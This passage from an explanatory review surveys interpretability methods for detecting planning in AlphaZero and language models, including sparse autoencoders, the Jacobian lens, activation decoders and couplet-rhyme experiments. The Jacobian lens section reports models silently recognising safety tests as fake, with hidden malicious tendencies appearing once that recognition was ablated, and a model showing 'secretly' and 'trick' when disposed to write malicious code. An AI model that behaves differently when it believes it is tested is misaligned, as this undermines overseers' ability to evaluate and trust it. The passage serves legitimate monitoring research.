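A toy example with two-number hidden states shows what the L1 norm does. Suppose that z⁺ exceeds z⁻ by (2, 0) at the first step and by (1, 0.5) at the second, and that the margin is 1. The vector (0.5, 1) satisfies both constraints, with a score of 1 at each step, and has a norm of 1.5. The vector (1, 0) also satisfies them but has a norm of 1, so the method selects it instead. This vector uses only the first number of the hidden state. Minimising the norm thus enforces the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

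The vector may capture an incidental difference between the lines, such as the queens staying on the board in the chosen line but being exchanged in the rejected one. A less obvious danger is that AlphaZero chooses lines by their expected result, so a vector that represents only how good the position is for AlphaZero could satisfy all the constraints. Such a vector would accurately reflect AlphaZero's evaluation but reveal nothing about its plan for winning.

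Schut and colleagues therefore filter the vectors in two ways. To test whether a concept is teachable, they give positions that illustrate it to another AI agent that doesn't yet know it, and measure whether this helps the agent with a task. To test whether it is novel, they compare the space spanned by hidden states from AlphaZero's games with the space spanned by hidden states from human games. They keep a concept only if it contains information found in the AlphaZero space but missing from the human one. The human games span the larger space when one compares the boards themselves, so AlphaZero's games aren't simply more varied. The filter can show that human games don't lead the network to represent the concept, but not that no human understands it.

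### Four grandmasters as students

For the final test, Schut and colleagues used the surviving vectors to select chess positions and gave them as puzzles to four of the world's top grandmasters. In one of these positions, most players would continue their attack by capturing on h5 with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, and its search finds no other plan that keeps the advantage. The grandmasters attempted puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the same concepts, and then attempted more puzzles.

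All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people learn early on which ideas belong in which kind of position, while AlphaZero applies ideas more freely.

A before-and-after comparison of four players cannot easily separate learning a concept from getting used to the puzzles. A grandmaster who has seen several strange queen retreats may start to look for them. Even if the players learned the concept, this would only show that the selected positions have something teachable in common. Steering could test whether AlphaZero uses the vector. A researcher could add v to the hidden states in a fresh position where the network chooses the rook capture, and see whether it switches to the regrouping move more often than with random vectors of the same length. If v merely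 represented a good position, adding it should raise the network's evaluation without favouring that move.

### Sparse features and what their labels leave out

A language model usually writes one continuation and has no search tree with rejected lines to compare it with. Researchers have therefore mostly tried to split the hidden states themselves into parts. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that converts a hidden state h into a much longer list of feature activities f, and then rebuilds h from them:

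f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the size of f, so that only a few features are active on any one token. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. This method extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

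A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a layer's feed-forward step from that step's input rather than rebuilding its own input. A researcher can substitute it for the step and use its weights to trace how features in earlier layers activate features in later ones. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the outputs of several later layers. Researchers have used such tracing to draw the circuit by which a planned rhyme affects the words leading up to it.

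When looking for a plan, the most useful result would be a feature that is active several tokens before a word and has a label matching that word. The label usually comes from reading the inputs on which the feature is most active, and it can easily be too narrow. A feature labelled "God" might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. In the accountant sentence, a feature labelled "accountant" might stand for any office job. Suppressing it could remove both "an" and "accountant", which would look like the loss of a specific plan even though the model had represented only the general type of noun. The researcher can check by suppressing the feature in sentences that lead to "auditor" or "secretary", where suppressing a true "accountant" feature should have little effect.

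A label can also be too broad. Sparse autoencoders suffer from feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature labelled "animal" might stay inactive for parrots because a parrot feature activates instead. In the story task with the chatty parrot, a researcher who watched only the "animal" feature would then wrongly conclude that the model had not yet prepared an animal.

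The features may also not belong to the model. The usual overall scores for sparse autoencoders often can't distinguish features that reflect learned computation from those found in networks with random weights, so a random network is as useful a control here as it was for the chess probes. In Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on sparse autoencoders, Christopher Potts cites the finding that they do worse than even simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark. A transcoder adds another risk, because its circuit describes the transcoder rather than the feed-forward step it replaces. To support any claim about a plan, researchers therefore need to repeat the suppression in the unmodified model.

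### A lens for words the model could say

The logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues adapted for Leela, assumes that every layer stores information in the same coordinates as the final layer. Its readings make little sense in the early layers of language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a correction, the Jacobian lens.

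The correction starts from a small change to the hidden state h at layer ℓ and position t. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden states at position t and at every later position t′. For small changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts similar to the model's training text:

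J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and the result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such a hidden state tends to make the model output, now or later.

The averaging separates a representation's tendency to make the model say a word from its effects in a particular context. In the accountant sentence, a representation of "accountant" also makes the model more likely to write "an", so a Jacobian computed on that sentence alone would mix the two effects. Averaging over 1,000 unrelated prompts should mostly remove the link to "an" and leave the tendency to say "accountant".

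In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but the readings in its middle layers included "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", neither of which appears in the prompt or the answer. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or recognised search results as an attempt to plant instructions. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and switch to the next token in the last few. Hugging Face's *J-Space* demonstrates the method on a small open model, so researchers outside Anthropic can try it.

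Because J_ℓ averages over all later positions, a reading doesn't show when the model would say a word. A word near the top of the list could be the next word, the last word of the paragraph, or one the model would say only if asked. A word may also describe the present, as "halfway" does, so a researcher needs independent evidence that it concerns a later step before treating it as part of a plan. The lens also reads single tokens, so an intention such as "delete the logs before the audit" could appear only in pieces, perhaps as "delete" and "audit", without the order that makes it a plan. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases, but they believe the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. A reading that shows no sign of a plan is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

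### What a swap of two words has to change

Every token has its own direction under the lens, which Gurnee and colleagues call its J-lens vector. To test whether the model uses one, they exchange two. They write the hidden state as

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + r,

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for two words and r is the remainder, at right angles to both. The edited state is

h′ = c₂v₁ + c₁v₂ + r.

Whatever strength the hidden state gave to the first word now belongs to the second, and everything in r stays as it was.

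Suppose a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model might first identify the spider and then recall the number, without writing the animal's name. If a researcher swaps "spider" and "ant" in the middle layers and the answer changes from eight to six, later layers must have used the animal to find the number. Merely getting the model to start writing "ant" would be much weaker evidence. That result is close to guaranteed, because the J-lens vector for "ant" is defined as a direction that makes the model likelier to say "ant".

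The same reasoning applies to a rhyme swap in a couplet. If a researcher replaces the model's representation of "rabbit" with that of "habit" at the end of the first line, and the second line then ends in "habit", the model has an early representation that affects its later word. This is forward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, but the way the vector was constructed makes this result rather likely. The words in the middle of the second line are the better test. A line that would have led up to a hungry animal should now lead up to something a person does repeatedly. That change would be evidence of backward planning, and the vector's construction doesn't guarantee it. The spider example has no such middle part. It shows a hidden intermediate step, which the model could finish using before it writes any of the answer.

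Anthropic reports evidence of this kind of flexible use. Once "France" is active under the lens, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. To measure how important these representations are, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of hidden states that can be built by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors. The number of vectors allowed is somewhat arbitrary, and they vary it. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. A fairly complex hidden plan might therefore be likely to pass through the J-space, though the experiment doesn't rule out simpler plans elsewhere.

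The lens also gives evidence on whether models recognise safety tests without writing that they do. In some tests it showed "fake" or "fictional", and when the researchers ablated those representations, malicious tendencies appeared that had otherwise stayed hidden. The recognition evidently influenced what the model did, but it is a belief about the present situation, and the malicious behaviour it suppressed need not have been planned. In a model that had been given a disposition to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Those words are closer to an intention, but they don't specify any step of a plan.

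Gurnee and colleagues also tested their account through training. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not train its behaviour when it was not interrupted. That behaviour still improved, and the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity". Ablating the representations of these words largely undid the improvement. This is good evidence that a model uses some of the same representations for what it could say and for guiding its actions. It also slightly complicates monitoring, because training on one set of imagined conversations can change what the lens shows in others.

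### Decoders that answer questions about hidden states

A list of words leaves most of the interpretation to the reader. LatentQA and Activation Oracles instead train a language model, the decoder, to answer questions in plain English about another model's hidden states. The researcher records a hidden state from the model under study, inserts it into the decoder's hidden states at a placeholder in the prompt, and adds a question. During training, the right answers are known, for example because the researcher wrote the instructions that the first model was following. After training, the researcher can ask questions that nobody prepared labels for, such as "What will the next line end with?"

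This method is the most flexible, and it could in principle describe a plan with several steps in order. But it has the weakness of flexible probes to an extreme degree, because the decoder is a full language model and can easily guess "accountant" from traces of "financial records". The phrasing of the question makes this worse, since a decoder asked "What is the model planning to do?" will tend to describe a plan whether or not there is one.

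Controls can catch some of this. A second decoder that receives the prompt as text, without the hidden state, shows how much can be guessed from the prompt alone. The researcher can also include cases where there is nothing to find. For example, if a model is about to write digits that a program will draw at random, a decoder that confidently names the fifth digit before it is drawn has no basis for that answer in the hidden state.

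To show that the first model uses the information behind the decoder's prediction, the researcher has to change that model's hidden state and check its output. Suppose the decoder predicts that a story will introduce a parrot. Replacing the hidden state with one from a run that leads to a tortoise should change both the decoder's prediction and the story, including sentences before the animal appears. If only the prediction changes to "tortoise", the hidden state contains information about the tortoise that the story doesn't depend on at that point. If the story changes but the prediction is still "parrot", the decoder was probably relying on the rest of the prompt.

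### Were the neurons readable all along?

Sparse features became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron here is a unit in a layer's feed-forward step. It computes one number from the hidden state, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the hidden state. Many neurons appeared to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts because they rarely occur together.

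Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire in October 2026, argues that this was largely a misreading. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who had helped to establish the older view, now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Other neurons come to detect related things during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Each new meaning develops from an older one, whereas superposition would group unrelated things.

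There was some support for this view before the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora and colleagues repeated a case study that had used cross-layer transcoders and obtained similar results with ordinary neurons. Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical paper. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents study neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. The published estimates of legibility use quite different measures:

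| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A one-layer language model, 2023 | Median neuron's score on a rubric with a maximum of 14 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 2026 | Accuracy in predicting from a description whether a neuron fires in a passage, against random text | 95% |

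A pole is one end of a neuron's range, and a neuron can have different functions at its strongly positive and strongly negative ends. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports the newer GPT-2 XL figure, which is probably the fairest comparison with 2023 because the model is the same, although "interpretable" and "one main meaning" are still different tests. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything*, the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Cammarata gives the 90% only as a rough indication and explains that it depends on how one counts weak activations and what one accepts as a single thing.

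The 95% is also less demanding than it looks. A neuron that responds to Colorado will rarely fire on random text, so the overly broad description "places in the American West" would pass almost as well as "Colorado". Tigges and colleagues use a stricter test. They remove a neuron, put back activity that a model has simulated token by token from the description alone, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, it repaired 73% of the damage they estimate was repairable. That is a respectable result, and it comes from testing the description by its effect on the model, which is not done for most sparse feature labels.

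They also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the model's activations on every pass increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. But this is an average over text that is mostly easy to predict, so the error could have increased much more on the few tokens where a model has to work something out. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### From readable parts to long chains of thought

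Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been much more pessimistic in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), where it wrote that it was disappointed by the progress of attempts to understand networks in full, including its own. It thought most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, complex environments, agents that act over many steps, and long chains of thought. It recommended choosing a concrete goal and measuring progress on tasks that stand in for it, since useful work doesn't require near-complete understanding.

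The two texts disagree less than their tone suggests. Cammarata's evidence is about whether a person can say what one neuron does, while DeepMind's complaint is about whether knowing this explains what a model does over thousands of tokens. Cammarata could be right about single neurons even if that knowledge explains little of the model's longer behavior. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, made roughly this objection to the essay. In Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda also thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and doesn't regard the work as a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Goodfire researcher's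 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. Over a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, a model of that size would compute about three billion neuron activations. If one could discard the weakest 92.2%, as in the Qwen model, about 240 million would remain. Even if each had an accurate label, a reader would still have to find the few that connect an early intention to a late action.

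Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, as a crossword does, because each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. On this view, understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. A researcher who looks for "deception" directly would miss the smaller pieces from which deceptive behaviour is built. The hope is reasonable, though Cammarata calls its strongest version highly speculative. Goodfire's early results concern what neurons respond to and what they do within a forward pass, which is one step of the model's writing.

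A test on plans would have to span many such steps. A researcher could take a long solution to a mathematics problem, pick out neurons active near its start whose descriptions match a much later step, and suppress them. As a control, the researcher could instead suppress equally active neurons with unrelated descriptions. If the first intervention removes the later step and changes the steps between to suit a different route, while the control leaves the solution intact, then the readable neurons would have helped the researcher find a plan. If the model writes the same step anyway, the descriptions may still be correct, because the model may have rebuilt the plan from its earlier text, which it could still read.

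## Testing whether a language model plans a word in advance

The second line of a couplet has to lead up to its rhyme, so a researcher can use it to test for both forward and backward planning. The researcher changes the hidden states at the end of the first line, then checks whether the rhyme changes (forward planning) and whether the words before it change to fit (backward planning). The choice between "a" and "an" tests the same two things over a single word, and is easier to score because it has a right answer.

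Couplets are an imperfect test of planning because the model can attend to the last word of the first line throughout the second. It could therefore generate most of the second line without having selected a rhyme, and use that word only when the rhyme is due.

### A rabbit at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a cross-layer transcoder, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the newline token between the two lines. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected "green", which rhymes with nothing in the first line, and the model still used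 it.

The most convincing evidence is that one intervention changed the words leading up to the planned word as well as the planned word itself. "Like a starving" sets up an animal, and "a powerful" sets up a habit.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the figures. The injected word appeared in the new line in 70% of 25 poems, and the same intervention had no effect at other positions. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. The proportion of about half is better evidence of how often the model plans, because the 70% measures how well it follows a goal that researchers inserted.

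Maar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't check. They also note that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the last word of the first line. That position turned out to matter a great deal in open models.

### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the article task, using 458 descriptions of occupations and objects. All five wrote "a" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. Only the 14B model did as well when "an" was correct, and the two smallest models always wrote "a".

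When the researchers supplied the right article, even the smaller models produced the intended noun fairly often. The counting task showed more clearly that small models could work out a later word without using it to choose an earlier one. They wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog" because they did not use the number in time to choose the verb.

To find planning features, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active at "is" and either promoted the coming noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most. Setting these features to zero in sentences the model had got right lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying them by five in sentences the model had got wrong raised it sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect where the right answer was "a", presumably because a model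 can get "a" right by default.

When they held all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. The noun's representation therefore acts mainly through later features, such as one for saying "an", rather than by directly making that article more likely. The 4B and 8B models had far fewer planning features active in the sentences they got wrong, so they seem to fail at least partly because they represent the noun too weakly.

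Results in other languages were mixed. For the Spanish choice between "el" and "la", the models had few planning features and the interventions had little effect. Chinese puts a measure word before many nouns, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and the right one depends on the noun. When Hanna and Ameisen exchanged planning features between ten Chinese sentences, the models produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did so more often.

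Maar and colleagues used questions to test whether models choose an article to fit a noun that comes later. They chose pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and computed the average difference between the hidden states for questions that lead to one noun and questions that lead to the other. Adding this difference to the hidden states near the end of a new question shifted the answers towards the other noun and its article in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

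The article alone is weak evidence, because the two sets of questions differed in article as well as noun, so the added vector may have carried both. A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B handles this problem better. One question mentions seven keys, four of them lost, and asks how many are left. Steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the text without steering, the model never wrote "1". The verb alone therefore can't explain the change, so the vector must have carried something about the number. But this question was unusually responsive to steering, which produced "1" only 9% of the time across the test questions whose answer was 3.

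The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about small models. Hanna and Ameisen required a model to choose "an" correctly without help. Maar and colleagues tested whether pushing a model towards another noun shifts the article at all, on questions they chose because small models could answer them.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

For their couplets, Maar and colleagues used ten families of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", with 105 first lines for each. The steering vector from family A to family B was

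s = 1.5 × (average hidden state for B − average hidden state for A),

where the averages come from one layer and one position in 85 of the lines. They added s at that single place in the remaining lines of family A and let the model write the second line. For each model and pair of families, they kept the layer and position that worked best. Most models then produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. This is a large part of the evidence for their claim that implicit planning is universal from 1B parameters upwards.

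Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

In the lower layers, the hidden state at a word mostly represents that word. Steering the hidden state at "wing" towards "-ight" there may therefore have the same effect as ending the line with a word like "light". A model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would respond in the same way, because it would attend to the altered hidden state when it chose. The result shows that the model's rhyme depends on what it stored about the word it read, which must be true of any model that rhymes, whether or not it represents the rhyming word before writing it.

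Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word, which came on average eight tokens after the newline. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, this gap grew from 0.11 at 1B parameters to 0.38 at 27B.

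They then patched hidden states between the prompts of five pairs. In one pair, the first line ended in "fright" or "fear", and a successful patch made the "fright" version rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the percentage of successes when they replaced the states of all layers at one position:

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
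| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Patching the newline substantially changed the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B. In the other large models, the probe could detect the rhyme at the newline, but patching the newline did not change the rhyme. Those models therefore contained information about the rhyme at that position but did not depend on it there.

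Patching Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time showed that the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers, then lost its influence around layer 30 of 62, as the newline gained influence. The newline's effect peaked at 63% in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. An interval this wide is to be expected with only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui traced the shift to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the newline. Patching only that path produced the new rhyme in 57% of cases, while patching random sets of heads had no effect.

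Jacopin looked for the Haiku mechanism in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using publicly available cross-layer transcoders. "Prolepsis" in the paper's title means that a network commits to a decision early and no later layer corrects it. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given only one line, so the prompts contained a complete couplet and most of another. One prompt ended with "And found a hidden passage", and the model had to supply the rhyme for "about". Jacopin suppressed the "-out" features and injected a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when the injection was at the final token of the prompt, but stayed near 0.00000005 when it was at any other position.

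The paper, from April 2026, first presented this as a replication of the Haiku result, but a correction in July withdrew part of the claim. The intervention works at the last token before the rhyme word, and later experiments showed that it has no effect at the newline in these models. An injection at that last token affects the next word, and the prompt had already supplied the rest of the line, so the model had no later word to plan for and no intermediate word to adapt. The spike shows that the feature can make the model output "around", which is compatible with the model choosing every rhyme at the last moment.

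### Words that lead up to the rhyme

To test whether the second line leads up to its rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete what was left. For example, they checked whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" would write "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick". All 23 models produced the original type of rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led to the original one. In one example of steering, the first line ended in "a bird's wing" and Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

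This test is better suited to detecting backward planning than a count of rhymes, but a high score can have other explanations. A first line that ends in "night" tends to be about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may favour "light" without any plan. Steering partly addresses this because the first line stays the same, but a vector for "-ight" could still carry some of the meaning of "light" and "night". A model may also end its line wherever a rhyming word fits, in which case the last few words would predict the rhyme even though the model had not planned it.

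Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen3 models on 985 first lines and got a more negative result. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they reversed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for a new one, the 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words of the second line also changed more than they would from random sampling.

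Hanna and Ameisen then took the original second line and the steered one, removed the last word from each, and let the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the different words in the steered line didn't make the new rhyme more likely. They conclude that these models plan forward but not backward in couplets.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the two completion tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so only the second line could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept both, and this strong push towards the new rhyme may hide a small effect from the second line's words. The results for their two largest models did lean in the expected direction. In these models, the second line probably contributes a little to the choice of rhyme, but too little to matter while the steering is on.

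Both groups also found that the rhyme influences the line mainly near its end. In the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced, the larger models showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break made the models attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Strengthening these features early in the line made the models rhyme more than two words too soon, sometimes several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

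Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry information about the rhyme. Giving only these heads the activations they have under steering recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line.

A model that represents a rhyme word only a few words early can still fit the words before it to the rhyme. In some Qwen3 14B couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen amplified similar features for target words while models continued simple children's stories. Larger models were more likely to adapt the words before the target, for example by writing "had a recurring dream" when the target was "dream". But even in the 14B model, only 10% of continuations contained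 the target word, made sense and had earlier wording adapted to the target.

### Planning and improvisation in one model

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Their procedure found no feature at any point before the rhyme that both encoded "habit" and influenced the words leading up to it. The circuit contained features for sounds and features for compulsion, the latter activated by phrases such as "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" mattered only at the final word. The model seems to have improvised the rhyme, which was also Haiku's second choice.

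This comparison covers only one prompt. The procedure also examined only features from the feed-forward steps, so it could have missed a plan that the attention heads carried.

The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues tested 60 basic Python problems that it solves and found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and no clear answer in the other 36. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the index 1 in the sorting rule. A feature already promoted "1" before the model wrote the comma that introduces the rule, a few tokens before the index itself. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the rule.

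I would be a little careful with such cases because "1" is very common in code. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their test, which some features passed even though only one of the ten tokens they promoted was related to the task.

The base model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In one failure, it represented both a token from the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one. Suppressing the minus sign led it to the correct formula. Instruction tuning may therefore help a model choose between plans it could already form.

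### Inserting a goal and replacing one

Steering and patching support different conclusions. A steering vector is an average that the researcher computes and usually scales up, so adding it can create a state that the model would never produce by itself. A changed rhyme shows that later parts of the network can use rhyme information at that position, but the model may not normally put any there.

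A patched state, by contrast, was produced by the model itself. If Gemma 3 27B stored nothing about the rhyme at the newline, copying the newline's state would not change the rhyme. Successful patching is therefore better evidence about the model's own representations.

But patching also inserts a goal from another poem. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the newline might influence the rhyme only when its state has been replaced with a foreign one. To test whether the model needs its own representation, a researcher has to remove it without supplying another. Maar and colleagues did something close to this in Gemma 3 27B by preventing later tokens from attending to particular positions. When they blocked both the last word and the newline, the model could no longer rhyme well. When they blocked only one, it still could, though its second lines led up to their rhymes best when both were available.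 The newline is thus one of two sources the model can use for the rhyme, and blocking it alone would have made it look unimportant.

The difference between steering and patching explains little of the conflict between the studies. Ma and Rui repeated their comparison with steering vectors and found the same pattern. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the newline produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases, while patching peaked at 63%. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the expectation that an enlarged steering vector has a stronger effect than a patched-in natural state. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, steering at the newline had no effect, and neither did patching.

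Patching matters more for claims that rest on probes. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story experiment of Dong and colleagues, in which a probe predicts the animal that will appear in the next sentence. The probe again worked well on some models. They then replaced every layer's state at the prompt's last token with the corresponding state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other prompt's animal appeared in less than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change.

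The model could still have inferred its original animal from the rest of the prompt, so this doesn't rule out a plan spread over several positions. But the sentences show little sign of such a plan. In "a small, curious fox", for example, the words before "fox" would suit many other animals.

### What each group can claim

All the models tested use the rhyme before they reach the final word, and their second lines lead up to it better than chance. The steering results do not show that a 1B model has chosen a rhyme word when it starts the line. The claim by Maar and colleagues that implicit planning is universal therefore holds only if planning does not require choosing the word that early.

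Ma and Rui found only one model that relies on the newline, but they did not test Gemma 2. Maar and colleagues found a newline effect in Gemma 2 9B. The other models Ma and Rui tested may still plan, by storing the rhyme at the last word of the first line and using it from there. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama 3 70B showed no newline effect and Gemma 2 9B did.

Hanna and Ameisen say that even large models seldom plan far ahead, but their large models have at most 14B parameters, so their claim doesn't conflict with the findings on Gemma 3 27B or Claude 3.5 Haiku. All the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the failures to find planning are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

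Among open models, the evidence for planning is strongest in Gemma 3 27B. Patching shows that its own states at the newline can determine the rhyme, and steering at the newline produces lines that lead up to the new rhyme. But the model may mostly store a sound there rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night", which belong to the same rhyme family, they could change the probability of a particular word by at most 50 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Haiku is the only one of these models with good evidence that it stores a particular rhyme word at the line break.

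For anyone who reads or designs such experiments, the main results support the following claims:

| Result | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the rhyme at the newline | The information is there | Whether the model uses it |
| Steering at the last word of line one changes the rhyme | The rhyme depends on what the model stored about that word | Whether the model represents any future word |
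| Steering at the newline changes the rhyme | Later computation can use a rhyme placed there | Whether the model normally places one there |
| A patch at the newline transfers another poem's rhyme | The model's own states there can determine the rhyme | Whether the earlier words adapt, and whether the model needs that position |
| Blocking a position makes the rhymes worse | The model needs something from that position | What it needs |
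| Injecting a feature just before the rhyme word changes that word | The feature promotes the word | Any planning at all |
| After a change at the newline, the second line alone predicts the new rhyme | The words lead up to a rhyme | Whether the model had a particular word in mind |
| Suppressing one word's features at the newline changes that word and the words leading up to it | The model planned that word in that text | How often it does so |

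A failed intervention at one position is evidence only that the model didn't depend on that position alone. Before concluding that a model improvises, a researcher should also change the last word and the newline together, and test a few positions within the second line, where a short plan may first appear. It also helps to report how often the model rhymes without intervention, because a target rhyme rate of 40% looks low by itself, but much less so if the model normally rhymes only 60% of the time.

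## Measuring how far ahead hidden states reach

A long chain of thought has no single important future word at a roughly known place, as a couplet does, so researchers usually measure its planning horizon by testing predictions across a range of distances. They record the hidden state at one position, train a probe to predict the token k positions later, and repeat this for increasing k. The horizon is the largest k at which the probe still beats a baseline that ignores the hidden state. Ma and Rui found no such advantage at eight tokens in general text, so by this measure the horizon there was shorter than eight tokens.

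How far ahead hidden states appear to reach depends on the baseline and on what the probe has to predict. Exact tokens vary with the wording, so researchers also try to predict the length of the reasoning or the final answer.

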